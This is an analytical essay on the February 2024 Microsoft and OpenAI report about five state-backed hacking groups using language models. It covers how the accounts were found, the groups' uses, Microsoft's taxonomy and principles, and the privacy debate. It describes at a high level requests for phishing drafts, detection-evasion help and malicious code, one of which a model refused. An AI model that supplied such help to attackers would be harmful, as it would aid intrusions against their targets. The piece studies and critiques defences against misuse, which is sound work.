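# Microsoft and OpenAI's February 2024 report on state-backed hackers using language models

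## What did Microsoft and OpenAI disclose, and how were the accounts found?

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that five hacking groups linked to the governments of Russia, North Korea, Iran and China had been using OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI had closed the groups' accounts. The models are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write prose or computer code. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on them. Microsoft calls the groups Forest Blizzard (Russia), Emerald Sleet (North Korea), Crimson Sandstorm (Iran), and Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon (both China). All five are state-affiliated threat actors. A threat actor is a person or group that carries out hostile activity against computer systems, and it is state-affiliated if it works for a government or investigators judge it to be linked to one. Skilled threat actors,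 usually state-backed, that pursue chosen targets over a long period are also called advanced persistent threats (APTs).

Microsoft and OpenAI made the announcement in two coordinated blog posts. Microsoft's post, the longer one, profiles each group, classifies the ways it used LLMs, and sets out four principles for dealing with hackers who use AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) has one sentence on each group's activity and links to Microsoft's post for the technical detail. Microsoft reported no significant attack using the models it was monitoring, and OpenAI said its models gave hackers little they could not get from other tools.

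Microsoft published a third document the same day, the sixth issue of its security bulletin Cyber Signals. The issue, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), covers the five groups in about a page and a half. Much of the rest concerns defence, including the merits of Copilot for Security, an AI product that Microsoft was then testing with customers. This mixture annoyed some people in the field. Bajak's *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use...* (2024) quoted Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, who asked why the companies did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create".

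McGraw's "they" was fair, because the two companies were closely tied. *Nation-State Hackers Use AI to Boost Cyber Operations* (Pashankar, 2024) reported that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and CyberScoop's *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models* noted that OpenAI relied heavily on Microsoft's computers to train its models. Both companies had a commercial interest in showing that they could police the technology, and they were the public's only source for most of what follows.

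Officials had already said that hackers were using AI. On 9 January 2024 Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, told a conference that "bad actors" were using it to write better English to their victims (Fordham Now, *Hackers Use AI to Improve English, Says NSA Official*). Later that month South Korea's intelligence service told reporters that North Korean hackers were using generative AI to search for targets and for hacking technologies (The Korea Times, *N. Korea attempts to use generative AI for hacking attacks*, 2024). On 24 January the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that every type of threat actor, state and non-state, was already using AI to some degree. These statements were general, and Satter's *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran using its AI tools*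 described specifics as having been "thin on the ground". The February posts named groups and matched each to a kind of use, and the information came from the company whose models they had used. Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, told Satter it was one of the first such disclosures by an AI company, "if not the first".

### From known infrastructure to closed accounts

The leads came from Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the company's team for tracking hacking groups. In February 2024 it was following more than 300 threat actors, including 160 nation-state actors and 50 ransomware groups, which are criminals who lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Tracking a group largely means recording the online identities and infrastructure it uses and reuses, including the servers and internet addresses it works from. Microsoft's analysts and automated systems continually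 compare these records, so they can link new activity to a known group.

Microsoft explained the origin of the findings in one sentence of its post. Microsoft Threat Intelligence started with hackers it already knew and saw activity involving LLMs in what it had "collected from known threat actor infrastructure". It shared this with OpenAI "to identify potential malicious use or abuse" of OpenAI's platform, and OpenAI then identified accounts associated with the groups and terminated them. OpenAI described its side only in general terms, saying that its investigators use the company's own models to pursue leads, analyse how adversaries interact with the platform, and try to work out their aims.

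Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, gave a little more detail in an email quoted in SC Media's *Microsoft, OpenAI reveal ChatGPT use by state-sponsored hackers*. She wrote that security teams watch how accounts, IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) and other infrastructure behave to learn how attackers operate and what they are capable of. This can lead the teams to block connections and have accounts suspended. To identify the group behind an activity, she wrote, Microsoft follows "industry accepted best practices". She added that this activity had appeared in the signals Microsoft normally uses to do so, and that the company had worked with OpenAI "to build confidence in our findings".

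Microsoft may have traced the accounts from servers it already knew the hackers used. This is a natural inference from Microsoft's sentence and DeGrippo's email, but neither company has confirmed it for any of the five groups. For example, Microsoft might know from an old intrusion that a certain server belongs to Forest Blizzard, and notice that server connecting to ChatGPT. It could then give OpenAI the server's address and the time of the connection, and OpenAI could search its logs for the account and read what its owner had been asking. Microsoft did not explain what it could see from the infrastructure. It may have seen only that a connection took place, or it may have seen the text as well.

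It is also unclear whose services all the accounts were on. OpenAI said it terminated OpenAI accounts. Microsoft said "all accounts and assets" of each group had been disabled, without saying whose services they were on, and its post mostly refers to "LLMs" without naming a product. Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud business, so some of the activity could have taken place there.

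The method also misses any hacker who reaches the model from infrastructure that Microsoft has not already linked to a group. OpenAI conceded in its post that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse, and Straight Arrow News' *US adversaries harness OpenAI services to enhance cyberattack capabilities* reports a similar admission from Microsoft. CyberScoop reasonably concluded that the companies had probably caught only a small part of what foreign hackers were doing with AI. A group willing to use OpenAI's monitored service was probably also trying open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account at the developer, and where no company could monitor it. The problem remained in October 2025, when OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how threat actors use any one model if those actors spread their work over several, as reported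 in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

### What the companies held back

Neither post gives the number of accounts. Neither Rotsted nor Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, would discuss with Satter how many accounts they had suspended or how much activity there had been. An OpenAI spokesperson also declined to give SC Media any details beyond the blog post. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "Forest Blizzard used our services" means one officer on one afternoon or a whole unit over a year.

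Microsoft and OpenAI also gave almost no dates. The only period Microsoft gave for any group's use of LLMs is "throughout 2023", for Salmon Typhoon. If Salmon Typhoon was using the models for most of a year before the announcement, either the companies watched it for months before they acted, or they found it late and reconstructed its activity from stored records. Both are defensible (investigators often watch before they act), but they have very different implications for how well detection worked and how fast a known Chinese hacking group loses access to ChatGPT.

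The companies described the prompts and outputs but published none of them, and they named no victims. Microsoft wrote that Crimson Sandstorm had used LLMs to generate phishing emails, including one aimed at prominent feminists. It did not say that anyone had received that email. Pashankar wrote in a news story that the email "was used to lure famous feminists", which goes further than Microsoft did.

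The most important omission is the evidence for attribution. Everything in the two posts depends on Microsoft's prior judgement that particular infrastructure belonged to particular groups, and Microsoft gave none of its technical grounds for that judgement. It may well have had a good reason, since a group that learns which of its servers exposed it will stop using them. Joyce said of his own agency's secrets in January that "what we know is not nearly as sensitive as how we know it". Microsoft did remark that Crimson Sandstorm's requests matched what the security community already knew of its behaviour. This offers some indirect support, because such a match would be a little surprising if the account belonged to someone else, but outsiders cannot check it without seeing the requests.

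Microsoft called the five groups "a sample of observed activity". It chose them because it thought they best represented the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs, or how a group typically works) that the industry would need to track in two public catalogues of attackers' methods. These are MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks that involve AI systems. Microsoft did not say how many other groups it had seen using LLMs, so the share of the 160 nation-state actors on its list that were using them can't be estimated from this sample.

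The accused governments did not answer in detail, and with so little evidence in public, they had no need to. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, told Reuters that China opposed "groundless smears and accusations" and favoured the "safe, reliable and controllable" deployment of AI. Russian, North Korean and Iranian officials did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment. Governments issue general denials like Liu's after most accusations of hacking, and his is weak evidence either way. Iran responded similarly to a later Microsoft report, in October 2025. Its mission to the United Nations rejected allegations that Iran was responsible for cyberattacks on the United States and reserved the right to self-defence, according to Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US* (2025).

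### The argument over spying

Some readers were more interested in how anyone knew what the hackers had typed than in the hackers themselves. On 20 February Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, argued in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* that the "only way Microsoft or OpenAI would know this would be to spy on ..." (Schneier, 2024). He assumed that the terms of service allowed it and said he wasn't surprised.

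Replies came quickly, some in the comments under his post. One reader compared OpenAI to an email provider that scans messages to filter out spam. On this view, people expect a company that runs a cloud service on its own machines to look out for abuse, so "spying" is the wrong word. Another reader suggested that the hackers might have been detected by other means and only afterwards seen to be using LLMs.

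The second reader's guess fits Microsoft's account well. Schneier had quoted a passage from Cyber Signals, which mentions "detected" adversaries but doesn't describe how they were detected. The sentence about known infrastructure is in the longer blog post. If that sentence is accurate, Schneier's "only way" is too strong as a claim about how the companies found these accounts, because they could start from servers already linked to the hackers and did not need to search everyone's conversations.

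Yet someone must have read the conversations, because knowing that a server connected to ChatGPT does not reveal that its user asked about radar imaging. Microsoft also reported that Salmon Typhoon had asked for help with potentially malicious code and that the model had declined, which would be hard to know without access to the exchange. In principle, Microsoft could have recovered the text from the hackers' own machines. But OpenAI wrote that it analyses how adversaries interact with its platform, and the simplest explanation is that its staff or its models went through the sessions of the accounts they had identified.

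It is less clear whether the companies were also monitoring everyone else. Microsoft's post hints that they were monitoring fairly widely. It says there had been no significant attacks using "the LLMs we monitor closely", and the company would have to look beyond five groups to know that about a whole service. CyberScoop also assumed that OpenAI can monitor use closely, because customers can reach its models only through a chatbot or programming interface that the company controls. None of this shows that people at either company read ordinary users' chats. Automated screening that passes a few suspicious cases to a human would be equally consistent with these descriptions.

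Schneier returned to the subject in June with Barath Raghavan in *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, an essay first published in IEEE Spectrum. It disputes the argument that monitoring is acceptable because people expect it. The essay draws on the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly, who observed in 1995 that each generation of researchers measured the decline of fish stocks against what was normal when their own careers began, so a ruinous decline looked like a series of modest losses. Schneier and Raghavan think the same has happened to privacy. People once ran software on machines they controlled, but most software now sends data back to its maker, and users have come to expect surveillance that their parents would have found strange. Because the US Supreme Court ties the right to privacy to what a person may reasonably expect, the public loses legal protection as it comes to expect less privacy.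 Schneier and Raghavan propose working out what a healthy system would look like and regulating towards that, instead of comparing each year with the one before.

This is a good answer to the spam-filter argument, because an expectation of monitoring cannot justify monitoring if companies can create that expectation by monitoring. But the essay does not address a better defence of what happened in February 2024, which is that the search was narrow. Investigating an account because an outside lead ties it to a known hacking group is closer to following up a tip than to reading everyone's mail, and many people who dislike mass monitoring would accept it. Schneier and Raghavan called it the "natural conclusion" that Microsoft had been spying on its AI users to look for hackers, and did not discuss the infrastructure. For the five groups, Microsoft's own explanation supports the narrower description.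 It remained unclear whether that description also fit the monitoring of OpenAI's other users, because neither company explained how much of their traffic it screened or who could read the results.

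## What did the five groups use the models for?

Most of the groups' requests would have looked ordinary coming from anyone else. OpenAI summed them up as looking up public information, translating, finding mistakes in code and doing basic programming. Microsoft gave more detail and sorted each group's activity under labels such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance". In Microsoft's naming scheme, the second word of a group's name indicates its country, so both Chinese groups are called Typhoon. Other security firms use their own names, and Microsoft says only that its groups "overlap" with theirs, because each firm defines groups based on the intrusions it has seen itself.

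Forest Blizzard is a Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft links to Unit 26165 of the GRU. Other researchers call it APT28 or Fancy Bear, and The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups* also gives the name BlueDelta. The group targets defence, transport, energy, government and IT organisations, and has been especially active against targets connected with the war in Ukraine. It asked LLMs about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and sought help writing basic scripts to automate tasks. Microsoft thought the satellite and radar research might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine, but OpenAI did not suggest this. The Record reported that the group "may be targeting" these technologies, whereas Microsoft had said only that the group was researching them. An intelligence officer briefing the army might have asked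 the same questions without planning an attack.

Emerald Sleet is a North Korean group also known as Kimsuky and Velvet Chollima. MITRE's *Kimsuky* (2019), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, adds the names Black Banshee, APT43 and TA427. The group spies on people who study North Korea. According to Microsoft, it posed as reputable universities and NGOs to get experts to reply with their views on foreign policy, which were themselves useful intelligence. Of the five groups, Emerald Sleet came closest to using LLMs for operations it was already running. It used them to find think tanks, government bodies and experts concerned with defence or North Korea's nuclear programme, and to draft material probably meant for spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to a person or organisation). It also asked about basic scripts, web technologies and publicly known vulnerabilities, including Follina,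 a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool. OpenAI described the experts more broadly, as specialists in Asia-Pacific defence, and did not name any vulnerability.

Microsoft judges that Crimson Sandstorm has ties to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Other firms call it Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten or Yellow Liderc. Since at least 2017 it has targeted defence, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology, often through social engineering, which means tricking people instead of breaking software. Besides the email aimed at feminists, it generated one that pretended to be from an international development agency. It also asked for help with app and web development, and for ways to avoid detection on a computer it had already broken into, including how to turn off antivirus software. OpenAI wrote that the group had researched "common ways malware could evade detection", whereas Microsoft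 wrote that it had tried to get help developing code to evade detection, which is more serious than reading about the subject. Microsoft did not say whether the model supplied any code.

Charcoal Typhoon is a Chinese group that overlaps with those others call Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel and BRONZE UNIVERSITY. It targets governments, universities, communications infrastructure, oil and gas companies and IT firms, mainly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. It also takes an interest in people around the world who oppose China's policies. The group used LLMs to research technologies and common security tools, to write and refine scripts, and to translate and compose messages, probably to manipulate targets. OpenAI adds that it researched "various companies". Only Microsoft reports that the group sought advanced commands and "deeper system access", which attackers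 want once they are inside a network. This may be the most worrying item in either post, but Microsoft gave it one vague sentence with no example, and described the group's technical use of LLMs overall as "limited exploration".

Salmon Typhoon, another Chinese group, overlaps with APT4 and Maverick Panda. It has previously targeted US defence contractors, government agencies and the cryptographic technology sector. It asked LLMs about intelligence agencies, prominent individuals, regional politics, US influence and other hacking groups, which Microsoft compared to using a search engine. The group also had LLMs translate technical papers and find errors in code. Microsoft mentions an interest in "concealment tactics within operating systems", and OpenAI says more specifically that the group looked up common ways to hide processes (running programs).

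Microsoft reported only one refusal, in which the model declined to help Salmon Typhoon with potentially malicious code, so the safeguards worked at least once against a skilled state-backed group. OpenAI, which had trained the model to decline such requests, did not mention the refusal. Microsoft did not say how many such requests there were, whether the group reworded them and tried again, or how the models responded when other groups asked for something similar. A model can refuse only what looks malicious, and a phishing email that poses as a university's invitation looks much like a real one. Both companies reported that groups had used LLMs to write material of this sort.

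### Microsoft's labels

Microsoft assigned 17 labels, of seven different kinds, to the uses described in the five profiles. In an appendix to the post, it proposed nine categories as a common vocabulary for tracking malicious use of LLMs. The table compares the labels with the categories, using shortened versions of Microsoft's names. In the table, "payload" means the part of an attack that carries out the attacker's goal on the victim's machine.

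| Activity | Forest Blizzard | Emerald Sleet | Crimson Sandstorm | Charcoal Typhoon | Salmon Typhoon | In the appendix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Yes |
| Reconnaissance | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | Yes |
| Social engineering | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | Yes |
| Operational commands | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | No |
| Vulnerability research | – | ✓ | – | – | – | Yes |
| Detection evasion | – | – | ✓ | – | – | Yes |
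| Technical translation | – | – | – | – | ✓ | No |
| Development of tools and programs | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Payload crafting | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Security feature bypass | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Resource development | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

The appendix is therefore a poor record of what the five groups did, since four of its nine categories apply to none of them. Microsoft wrote that the list drew on "other potential misuse of AI" as well as on its own analysis, but it did not mark which categories it had observed and which were hypothetical. It may have seen payload crafting by a group it chose not to profile. Someone who read only the list could easily conclude that state hackers had been caught writing payloads with ChatGPT, but neither company reported that.

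The two omissions are odder, because Microsoft called the appendix a "full list" but left out operational commands and technical translation, both of which it had just attributed to real groups. This looks like careless editing. The appendix also defines social engineering as "assistance with translations and communication", a phrase taken from the profile of Charcoal Typhoon that doesn't describe Crimson Sandstorm's phishing emails well.

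The same tick can also cover very different activities. "Reconnaissance" covers both Emerald Sleet choosing people to deceive, where the next step is to attack them, and Forest Blizzard reading about radar, where there may be no next step. Salmon Typhoon's single tick for scripting covers both the bugs that the model fixed and the code that it refused to write. Charcoal Typhoon's "tooling development" seems to belong under the development category, which Microsoft assigned to none of the groups. The scripting total is the most reliable, because OpenAI independently described help with code for all five groups, but I would not read much into the other totals.

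### What became of the categories at MITRE

Microsoft said it was working with MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues, to add these categories to one or the other. On 11 March 2024, less than four weeks after the announcement, MITRE created a single ATT&CK entry, T1588.007 (Artificial Intelligence), rather than adopting the list. MITRE's *Updates* (2024) dates version 15 of ATT&CK to 23 April, and Industrial Cyber's *MITRE unveils ATT&CK v15 with upgraded detections, analytic format, cross-domain adversary insights* confirms that it included the new entry.

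MITRE's entry cites Microsoft's report. A copy of the entry in Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that MITRE retrieved the report on the day it created the entry, so the report was very probably the starting point. MITRE's citation of OpenAI's post gives a retrieval date in September.

MITRE filed AI under "Obtain Capabilities", the heading for things attackers acquire, such as software tools and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The entry refers readers to techniques ATT&CK already covered, such as phishing, for what attackers then do with the AI. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains the general approach: AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, but the underlying actions stay the same. This seems right for most of Microsoft's categories. A phishing email is the same technique whether a person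 or a model wrote it, and the recipient's defences have to stop it in the same way.

Microsoft listed payload development as a category but did not match it to any group. Y-Security's copy of the MITRE entry still includes "even developing payloads" among the uses of AI tools and cites Microsoft's report. MITRE wrote that the tools "may" be used this way, which is fair, but citing a report on real hackers makes a possibility look like an observation. As of its October 2025 revision, the entry's only example group is Contagious Interview, which is not one of the five.

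MITRE took longer to record Emerald Sleet's use of AI. Its page on the group, revised in October 2024, listed dozens of techniques, none involving AI. In version 19 of ATT&CK, released in April 2026, MITRE added an entry for hackers who query public AI services. The entry, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), lists the group, under the name Kimsuky, as having used LLMs to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists Microsoft's February 2024 report as one of the entry's two sources. Version 19 also added "Generate Content", which covers phishing lures and other material produced by people or AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced further AI techniques in version 20, in October.

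The categories fit less naturally in ATLAS, which deals mainly with attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has an entry called "Generative AI", created in March 2025, which does not cite Microsoft's report. Microsoft seems to have dropped the categories too, since its follow-up report, *AI as tradecraft* (2026), is organised around the stages of an attack.

### "Limited, incremental"

OpenAI put its main conclusion under the title of its post: "Our findings show our models offer only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks." Further down, OpenAI says more carefully that the groups' activities were "consistent with" earlier assessments by red teams, people who look for weaknesses in a system by behaving like its attackers. Those assessments had found that GPT-4 added little to what publicly available tools without AI could already do. The comparison with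 other tools therefore came from the red teams, and the five groups' activities only didn't contradict it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes that work. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test early versions of GPT-4, including one with few safety measures. More than 50 took part, in fields from chemistry to law, including some cybersecurity specialists. OpenAI called the exercise qualitative and "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". It also warned that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that their backgrounds probably affected what they looked for.

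The cybersecurity experts tested whether GPT-4 could help find and exploit vulnerabilities, and whether it improved on current tools for social engineering. It could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for it to take in at once, but it was poor at building exploits for them. In the social engineering tests, it struggled to list targets and use recent information, but it drafted realistic messages when an expert supplied background on a target. One expert used it to write tailored emails to a company's employees. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting vulnerabilities or moving through networks, though it might speed up routine tasks such as reading logs and might lower the cost of some steps in an attack.

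This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4, used as a chatbot in 2022 and early 2023, could not do a hacker's hardest work. It is much weaker evidence about how much the model helped with easy work. The cybersecurity findings are expert judgements, with no success rates or timings. The same document includes a more direct comparison in its tests on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Red teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to traditional search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. Much of what Forest Blizzard and Salmon Typhoon did was broadly similar research. If GPT-4 saved them similar amounts of time, "incremental" might still be a fair word for the benefit, but it would be useful to an intelligence service that reads technical papers every day.

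The assessment also applied to only one model used in one way. Neither company said which models the groups had used, and the free version of ChatGPT ran on an older model, GPT-3.5. IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024) reported that by June 2024, researchers were exploiting flaws much more successfully by running GPT-4 as a team of cooperating agents.

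Microsoft reported seeing no significant attacks using LLMs and no "particularly novel or unique" techniques, though it did not define "significant". Both statements could be true even if LLMs were helping hackers a good deal, because a tool can make ordinary attacks easier without producing a new kind of attack. That help is also hard to see from outside. If Emerald Sleet polished an email with ChatGPT and sent it from its usual servers, the victim would receive an ordinary phishing email.

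The prompts also don't show how much the models helped. A model's incremental benefit is the difference between what a group achieved with it and what the group would have achieved with its other tools. A log of prompts covers only the first of these, and only partly, because it records what someone asked and what the model answered but not whether the answer was useful. Emerald Sleet had alternatives, since MITRE records that it has searched Google for vulnerabilities, tools and geopolitical trends. To measure what LLMs added, one would need to know how long the same research took with and without them, or how many experts replied to emails written each way. An experimenter could do this by giving similar teams the same task and letting only some of them use an LLM. The companies had no such comparison for the five groups, and their observations are compatible with a benefit anywhere from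 zero to fairly large.

The accounts may also have been a misleading sample. Microsoft found them through hackers it already knew, which favours established groups with plenty of skills and tools. Such groups would be expected to gain least from a chatbot's help with basic scripts, while a novice might gain much more. Groups could also have kept their worst requests for open-weight models running on their own machines. In 2026 Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that Kimsuky, one of the five, had since used local LLMs. If the groups were already splitting their requests this way in 2023, OpenAI would have seen the translation and debugging but missed whatever they thought too incriminating to type into ChatGPT.

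## What did Microsoft's four principles promise, and what has it done under them?

Microsoft set out four principles. First, when it detects an identified threat actor using any of its AI services, it will take "appropriate action" to disrupt the activity, such as disabling accounts, ending a service or limiting access to resources. Second, if it sees a threat actor using another provider's AI, it will "promptly notify" that provider and share relevant data, so that the provider can check the finding and act under its own policies. Third, it will regularly exchange information with other stakeholders about threat actors' use of AI. Fourth, it will tell the public and stakeholders what it has done, including the nature and extent of the use it detects in its own systems, "as appropriate".

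Microsoft applied the principles to state-backed APTs, the cybercrime syndicates it tracks, and "advanced persistent manipulators", a term it did not explain or apply to any of the five groups. Watts (2019), writing for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, used the term for well-resourced groups that try to manipulate opinion over a long period, work across all social media platforms, and know the platforms' rules well enough to stay within them. Microsoft uses the broader term "influence operations" for manipulative campaigns to change what an audience thinks or does. The principles don't cover lone beginners, who might gain more from a chatbot than any other kind of hacker.

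Microsoft gave itself wide discretion. In the first principle, "appropriate action" could mean closing every account a group holds or restricting just one, and in the fourth, "as appropriate" allows Microsoft to publish nothing. Some discretion is sensible, but Microsoft set no deadlines and appointed no outside auditor, and it would be hard to show that it had broken either principle. The second principle is the firmest, because Microsoft promised to notify the other provider without a similar qualifier. The fourth also covers only use within Microsoft's own systems, so it would not have required Microsoft to publish what it knew about accounts at OpenAI.

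### A ban based on who the user is

In a Reuters interview published in the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft says hackers from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran*, Tom Burt said Microsoft did not want the threat actors it had identified to have this technology, "independent of whether there's any violation of the law" or of the terms of service. Reuters called this a "blanket ban" on state-backed hacking groups. The principle in the blog post is weaker, because Microsoft could follow it by only limiting a group's access.

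Under a ban of this kind, Microsoft does not have to prove what a request was for. Forest Blizzard's questions about radar broke no obvious rule. A company that could act only on misconduct would have had to show that the questions were part of an attack or keep answering them. Influence campaigns pose the same problem if Watts is right that the people behind them take care to stay within the terms of service.

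The drawback is that this approach depends on identifying the user correctly. Microsoft has to be right that a set of intrusions is the work of, for example, Russian military intelligence, and also that a particular account belongs to that group. It has explained in outline how it attributes intrusions. Under the naming system Microsoft introduced in April 2023, a new cluster of activity gets a temporary name, "Storm" and a number, until analysts have high confidence about its origin or who is behind it. Before they give it a full name, they aim to know the group's infrastructure, tools, victims and motives. Microsoft has since worked with the security company CrowdStrike on a guide that matches the two firms' names for the same groups, partly to improve confidence in such identifications.

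Microsoft has said much less about the second judgement, which is more likely to harm an innocent user. Hackers often route their traffic through machines they have broken into, so a server on Microsoft's list could belong to a small business that doesn't know about the intrusion and whose staff also use ChatGPT. Careful analysts would look for this, but they could still make mistakes.

The principles do not mention a way for a user who loses access to appeal, or a duty to tell them why they lost it. Microsoft may deal with complaints through its ordinary customer channels. Even so, a user accused of belonging to Forest Blizzard has to rebut evidence that Microsoft keeps secret, whereas someone accused of misconduct can point to what they typed. Under the second principle, the other provider can check Microsoft's finding before acting on it, which is a partial safeguard, but Microsoft promised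 no equivalent check on decisions about its own services.

OpenAI's approach also has four parts, and some of the wording is nearly identical to Microsoft's, including the list of actions it may take against an account. OpenAI said it would monitor and disrupt malicious state-affiliated actors, exchange information with industry partners and others, use what it learns from misuse to improve its safeguards, and report to the public "when warranted". It did not extend these commitments to criminals or promise to notify other providers when a group was using their models. Microsoft's principles do not include a commitment to improve safeguards, although its post mentions such work elsewhere. That commitment may be the most useful of OpenAI's four, because better safeguards can also stop hackers whom nobody has identified. OpenAI argued that the methods of the most sophisticated actors indicate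 what may become widespread later.

### Microsoft's record since February 2024

Microsoft's best-documented action over misuse of its own AI was against a criminal network that it calls Storm-2139. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that people were using stolen customer keys to generate illicit content. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December. In January 2025, Masada, a lawyer at Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, announced in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company had revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards, and that a court order had allowed it to seize a website central to the operation.

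The following month, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleged that the network had resold access, along with instructions for making harmful material, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. The company said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

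The lawsuit went well beyond closing accounts, but it did not test the ban Burt described, because Microsoft could point to plenty of misconduct. Masada wrote that the activity broke US law and Microsoft's terms. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) relied on federal laws on computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, as well as Virginia state law. Three of the unnamed defendants did not appear to have made any forbidden content, and Microsoft sued them for getting into its systems unlawfully. Microsoft's two posts on the case presented the suit as part of its work against abusive AI-generated content and did not mention the February 2024 principles.

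There is much less on record about state-backed groups. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists the Digital Crimes Unit's major operations up to June 2026. Of those since February 2024, only the Storm-2139 case is described as involving misuse of Microsoft's own AI service. Only one operation targeted a state-affiliated group, Russia's Star Blizzard, and it concerned websites used for spear-phishing. Microsoft may well close such groups' AI accounts routinely without counting that as a major operation. In its March 2026 report, Microsoft says it disrupted thousands of accounts linked to fraudulent IT workers, but not whether any of them gave access to AI.

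The second principle has a clearer success. In July 2025, while investigating an intrusion that had lasted several months, Microsoft's incident response team found malware that used one of OpenAI's developer services to relay hidden commands. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), named after the malware, reports that the team shared its findings with OpenAI. OpenAI then disabled a key and an account that it believed the attacker had used. The account had made only limited calls to the service, so the attacker seems to have used it only to relay commands, not to ask a model for help. The case still falls under the principle, which covers AI services as well as models. But Microsoft published the report in November without saying when it had told OpenAI, so outsiders cannot check whether it did so "promptly".

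OpenAI is also probably the easiest company for Microsoft to notify, because the two work so closely together. The Storm-2139 case was a harder test because, according to the complaint, two of the defendants had tools for reaching several other companies' AI services, and a third had what appeared to be stolen Google keys. The second principle would require Microsoft to tell those companies, including its rival Google. Microsoft may have done so, but it doesn't mention it in either of its posts on the case.

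There is now a formal channel for the third principle. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

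In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had confidentially shared these kinds of information and that the Forum planned to bring in other AI companies. The update did not say how often members shared information or which company shared what, so outsiders cannot tell how much Microsoft contributed or whether any of it concerned state-backed hackers. That May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information.

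The agreement may also not cover much of what the five groups did. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines threats as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation" of advanced models. Storm-2139's activity fits this definition well. Emerald Sleet's may not, if the group opened an account and asked for help with an email. Microsoft's principle covers any use of AI by a threat actor that Microsoft detects, so the company would have to share a case like that another way.

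Publishing findings is another way to share them, and there is some evidence that it works. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a set of accounts used to invent job applicants. OpenAI recognised the pattern as consistent with a scheme, possibly connected to North Korea, that Microsoft and Google had already described publicly.

The fourth principle mentions both the nature and the extent of threat actors' use of AI. Microsoft has published a fair amount since 2024 about the nature of that use, but very little about its extent. In its posts on Storm-2139 and SesameOp and its March 2026 report, it does not say how many threat actors it has caught using its own AI.

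OpenAI now reports regularly on its disruptions. In February 2025 it called itself the first AI research lab to publish such reports, omitting Rotsted's qualifier "if not". Its 2026 reports include *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, and an October report on Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, covered in Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

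### The commercial objection

Gary McGraw's complaint that Microsoft sells defences for a problem it helps to create applies to the principles too. Microsoft announced them in a post that also promotes Copilot for Security, and much of the advice in its March 2026 report is to use its own security products. McGraw is right about the incentive, but the more secure models he asked for would have made less difference to the five groups, because most of their requests looked harmless.

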